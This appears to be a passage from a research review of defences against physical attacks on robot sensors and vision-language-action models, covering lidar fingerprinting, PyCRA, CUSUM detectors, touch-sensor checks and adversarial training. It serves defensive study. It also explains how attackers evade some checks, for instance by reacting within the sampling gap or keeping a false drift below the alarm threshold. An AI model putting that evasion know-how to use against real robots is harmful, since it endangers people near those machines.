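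Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, present a lidar chip designed to vary the relative strength of the two pulses as well. It accepts a pair only if

|Δt̂ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r̂ − r| ≤ ε,

where Δt is the interval it sent, r is the ratio of the two strengths, the hats mark measured values, and τ and ε are the tolerances. Both pulses travel the same path and lose the same share of their light. A pair sent with strengths of 5 and 3 might return with 0.05 and 0.03, but the ratio is still 5 to 3. An attacker's evenly strong pulses have a ratio of 1.

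In a test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, the lidar lost every point under attack without this check and kept 73% of them with it. Nonaka and colleagues scanned the scene twice with their prototype, at two laser strengths, and applied the check to the recordings afterwards. They tested one type of attack, indoors, and say that stopping an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require further defences. The ratio also becomes meaningless if strong light saturates the receiver. The check probably shortens the lidar's range too, because the lidar has to detect the weaker pulse of each pair.

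### Stopping to listen

A sensor that sends its own signal can also check for an attacker by briefly going silent. If it still receives a signal during the pause, the signal must come from somewhere else. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes PyCRA, a system based on this idea, and tests it on magnetic sensors of the type that measure wheel speed for anti-lock brakes. A simulation showed that a false speed from one wheel during braking on ice could make a car skid off the road.

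PyCRA pauses the sensor's signal at random, so the attacker has to notice each silence and stop transmitting. Shoukry and colleagues assume nothing about the attacker's computing power and rely instead on the time all equipment takes to react. The sensor can lengthen that time by weakening its signal before a pause, which makes the start of the silence harder to tell from noise.

In *Sampling Race*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) showed how to evade timing-based checks like this one. A digital sensor takes readings only at intervals. Suppose the sensor stops emitting its signal at one reading and takes the next 100 microseconds later. If the attacker notices the silence and stops within 20 microseconds, the next reading contains nothing suspicious. The defender can take readings more often, but the attacker can also buy faster equipment. Shin and colleagues concluded that no robust, general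 defence against false signals in such sensors existed at the time.

The sensor also measures nothing during each pause, and the method does not work for ordinary cameras or gyroscopes because they have no outgoing signal to switch off. When the check detects an attack, the robot still needs a safe response, because always stopping would let an attacker halt it at will.

### Checking against the robot's own motion

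A robot knows what commands it has given its motors, so it can predict roughly what its sensors should measure. Xiao and colleagues describe detectors that compare readings with a linear model of the robot's motion, and later ones that use more accurate nonlinear models. A common way to catch small but persistent differences is to add them up:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + |y_t − ŷ_t| − k).

Here y_t is the reading, ŷ_t is the prediction, and k is an allowance for ordinary error. The robot raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit.

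The delivery robot from the previous section reads its gyroscope 100 times a second. If k is 0.3 degrees per second and the limit is 20, then, ignoring noise, a false rotation of 0.5 degrees per second adds 0.2 to S at each reading and triggers the alarm after one second. A false rotation of 0.29 degrees per second never triggers it, yet after a minute the robot is about 17 degrees off course. A smaller k would catch this, but wind, a slippery floor or a heavier load would then cause false alarms.

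Nagata and colleagues had a similar problem with ISD-SLAM, their defence for robots that use lidar to locate themselves. It suppressed the sudden position errors that false points cause, but they found it hard to choose the best detection settings for an unknown route.

### Comparing touch with motor effort

Different kinds of sensors are less likely to share a weakness. In *PhantomTac*, Zhang and colleagues propose that robots with magnetic touch sensors compare the measured force with the gripper's motor current, the torque in the arm's joints and the speed at which the gripper closes. When a gripper really touches an object, its motor works harder and it closes more slowly. The controller would accept a contact only if at least one such change occurred along with the rise in force. If the motor strained while the touch sensor measured almost no force, the controller would treat this as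 a sign that a hidden magnet was cancelling the real force, and stop squeezing. After several consecutive inconsistent readings, it could ignore the touch sensor or switch to a cautious mode.

Zhang and colleagues report no test of this check. Most robots already measure these quantities, so it should be cheap to add, and it would probably have stopped the humanoid from withdrawing its hand before it touched the vase. However, it can confirm only that contact has occurred, not that the measured force is correct. When the arm picked up the paper box without a magnet, it took about 1.5 seconds from first contact to reach a firm grip. The motor current would already be rising during that time, so a magnet that exaggerates the force could pass the check and make the arm lift too soon. Soft or fragile objects may be harder still to check, because they barely resist the gripper.

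### Rejecting a corrupted exposure

Domeke and colleagues tested a defence against FLASH, their pulsed-light attack on cameras that merge several exposures. The defence compares the brightness of each exposure with the level predicted from clean or recent images. If one exposure differs too much, the software leaves it out and merges the others.

Commercial cameras do not give access to their separate exposures, so the researchers simulated night scenes, each with a short, a medium and a long exposure, and corrupted only the long one. The software detected the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and rejected no clean ones. The median error in the picture's brightness fell from 60.46% to 12.60%.

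The experiment is strong evidence that the software can find one bad exposure among three when the corruption is large, but it did not cover attacks on the short or medium exposure, or on several at once. An attacker who corrupts two of the three might make the clean one look like the exception. Sudden harmless changes, such as a passing headlight, could also make the software wrongly reject an exposure, and the clean simulated scenes would not reveal this.

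Brightness is a limited measure of success. The defence can restore the right brightness, but a dark scene loses detail without the long exposure, and a detector can miss a pedestrian in the grainy picture. If that exposure lasts eight times as long as the next one, leaving it out makes shot noise about √8, or 2.8, times as large relative to the signal.

The prototype also added a median delay of 109 milliseconds, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 1.2 metres. The researchers had not optimised it for speed. They suggest randomly shifting the timing of exposures as another defence. They did not test this, and warn that it could disrupt systems that expect images at regular intervals.

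### Training robot arms on simulated attacks

Another defence is to train the model on attacked images and leave the sensor unchanged. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu and colleagues retrained their four vision-language-action models on data in which 30% showed one of the six simulated camera attacks, at random strengths. They then repeated the simulated tests with the attacks at medium strength. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed before and after this training, averaged over the four sets of tasks.

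| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 → 74 | 97 → 96 | 94 → 92 | 86 → 86 |
| Laser blinding | 53 → 70 | 95 → 97 | 92 → 92 | 84 → 85 |
| Light projection | 42 → 45 | 96 → 96 | 91 → 92 | 85 → 85 |
| Laser stripes | 24 → 68 | 90 → 96 | 90 → 92 | 79 → 85 |
| Radio stripes | 43 → 62 | 96 → 96 | 92 → 92 | 84 → 84 |
| Radio truncation | 4 → 16 | 75 → 93 | 84 → 91 | 81 → 82 |
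| Ultrasonic blur | 0 → 44 | 68 → 97 | 89 → 93 | 79 → 84 |

OpenVLA, the most fragile model, improved the most. Its average across the six attacks rose from 28% to 51%, with large improvements against blur and laser stripes. The defence failed against light projection, where OpenVLA improved by only three points and completed slightly fewer long tasks than before. Under radio truncation, it still completed no long tasks.

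Truncation deletes part of the image, which training cannot restore. OpenVLA-OFT still recovered almost completely from the same attack, probably because it also uses a second camera and the arm's position. Training only slightly reduced performance on clean images. Lu and colleagues put the average loss at about 3%, but that figure matches only OpenVLA's loss, and the average over all four models is nearer 1.4 percentage points.

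The test does not support the paper's claim of robustness to "out-of-distribution" disturbances, meaning ones unlike the training data, because the models had been retrained on the same six simulated attacks. Training on five attacks and testing on the sixth would better show how a model handles a new one. The retrained models also faced only medium-strength camera attacks and no false voice instructions.

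The results also don't show that the defence works on a real arm. Before retraining, the camera attacks did far more damage on the real arm than in simulation. Three of the four models had little room to improve in simulation, so further gains there are weak evidence of how much the training would help against real lights and lasers.

### From small pixel changes to physical ones

Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the model's output for a given input. One common method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent label. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and a share p of the copies, more than half, receive that label, no perturbation shorter than

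R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change it. The function Φ⁻¹ is the same one that Ford and colleagues used to estimate the distance to the nearest error. With σ at 0.25 and p at 99%, R is 0.58.

A lamp can easily exceed this limit. Brightening every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by one level out of 255 produces a perturbation of length √150,528/255, or about 1.52. The model may well classify the brighter image correctly, but the certificate does not cover it.

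A certificate can instead cover the settings of one transformation. If T(x, φ) is the image x after a change with setting φ, such as an amount of brightening, the aim is to prove that the label stays the same for every φ in some range. For the four-input obstacle detector, a certificate for every possible change could cover only changes of less than 0.0375 per input, because the alternating pattern succeeds at that size. A certificate for uniform brightening alone could cover changes four times as large, but it would not cover the alternating pattern.

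Such a proof applies to a real attack only to the extent that T describes what the sensor does. For brightening, T would have to include uneven light, saturation and automatic exposure. No published certificates appear to cover faults such as rolling-shutter stripes, lost image rows or blur from a stabiliser fed false motion data.

Experiments also give little reason to expect that protection against small pixel changes will automatically extend to other kinds of change. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) strengthened image hashes, short codes that software uses to recognise copies of a picture, against adversarial changes. Its certificate covered only added perturbations of limited magnitude, and two of the hashing systems became more sensitive to geometric changes such as cropping and rotation. This agrees with the earlier finding that an adversarially trained classifier handled severe contrast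 changes worse than an ordinary one.

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large modern vision models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday image change, including brightness, contrast and compression. The models were generally not robust to these changes, which reduced accuracy in tasks that used the models' output. Further training on such changes made the models more robust without making them less useful.

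Researchers who test a defence only against the attacks it was built for can easily miss such failures. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) finds that defences tend to work against particular types of attack and that none works against all of them. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) reports that researchers evaluate defences on a limited range of attacks, and recommends adding noise, spatial distortion and changed surroundings to the tests.

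Training on a realistic model of the expected change is more promising. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes an experiment in which software learned from photographs how German traffic signs look different at night and in daylight. Ordinary classifiers recognised only about half the signs when the brightness changed. Classifiers trained with the learned brightness model did 10 to 20% better but still got at least three signs in ten wrong, even though no attacker had chosen the lighting.
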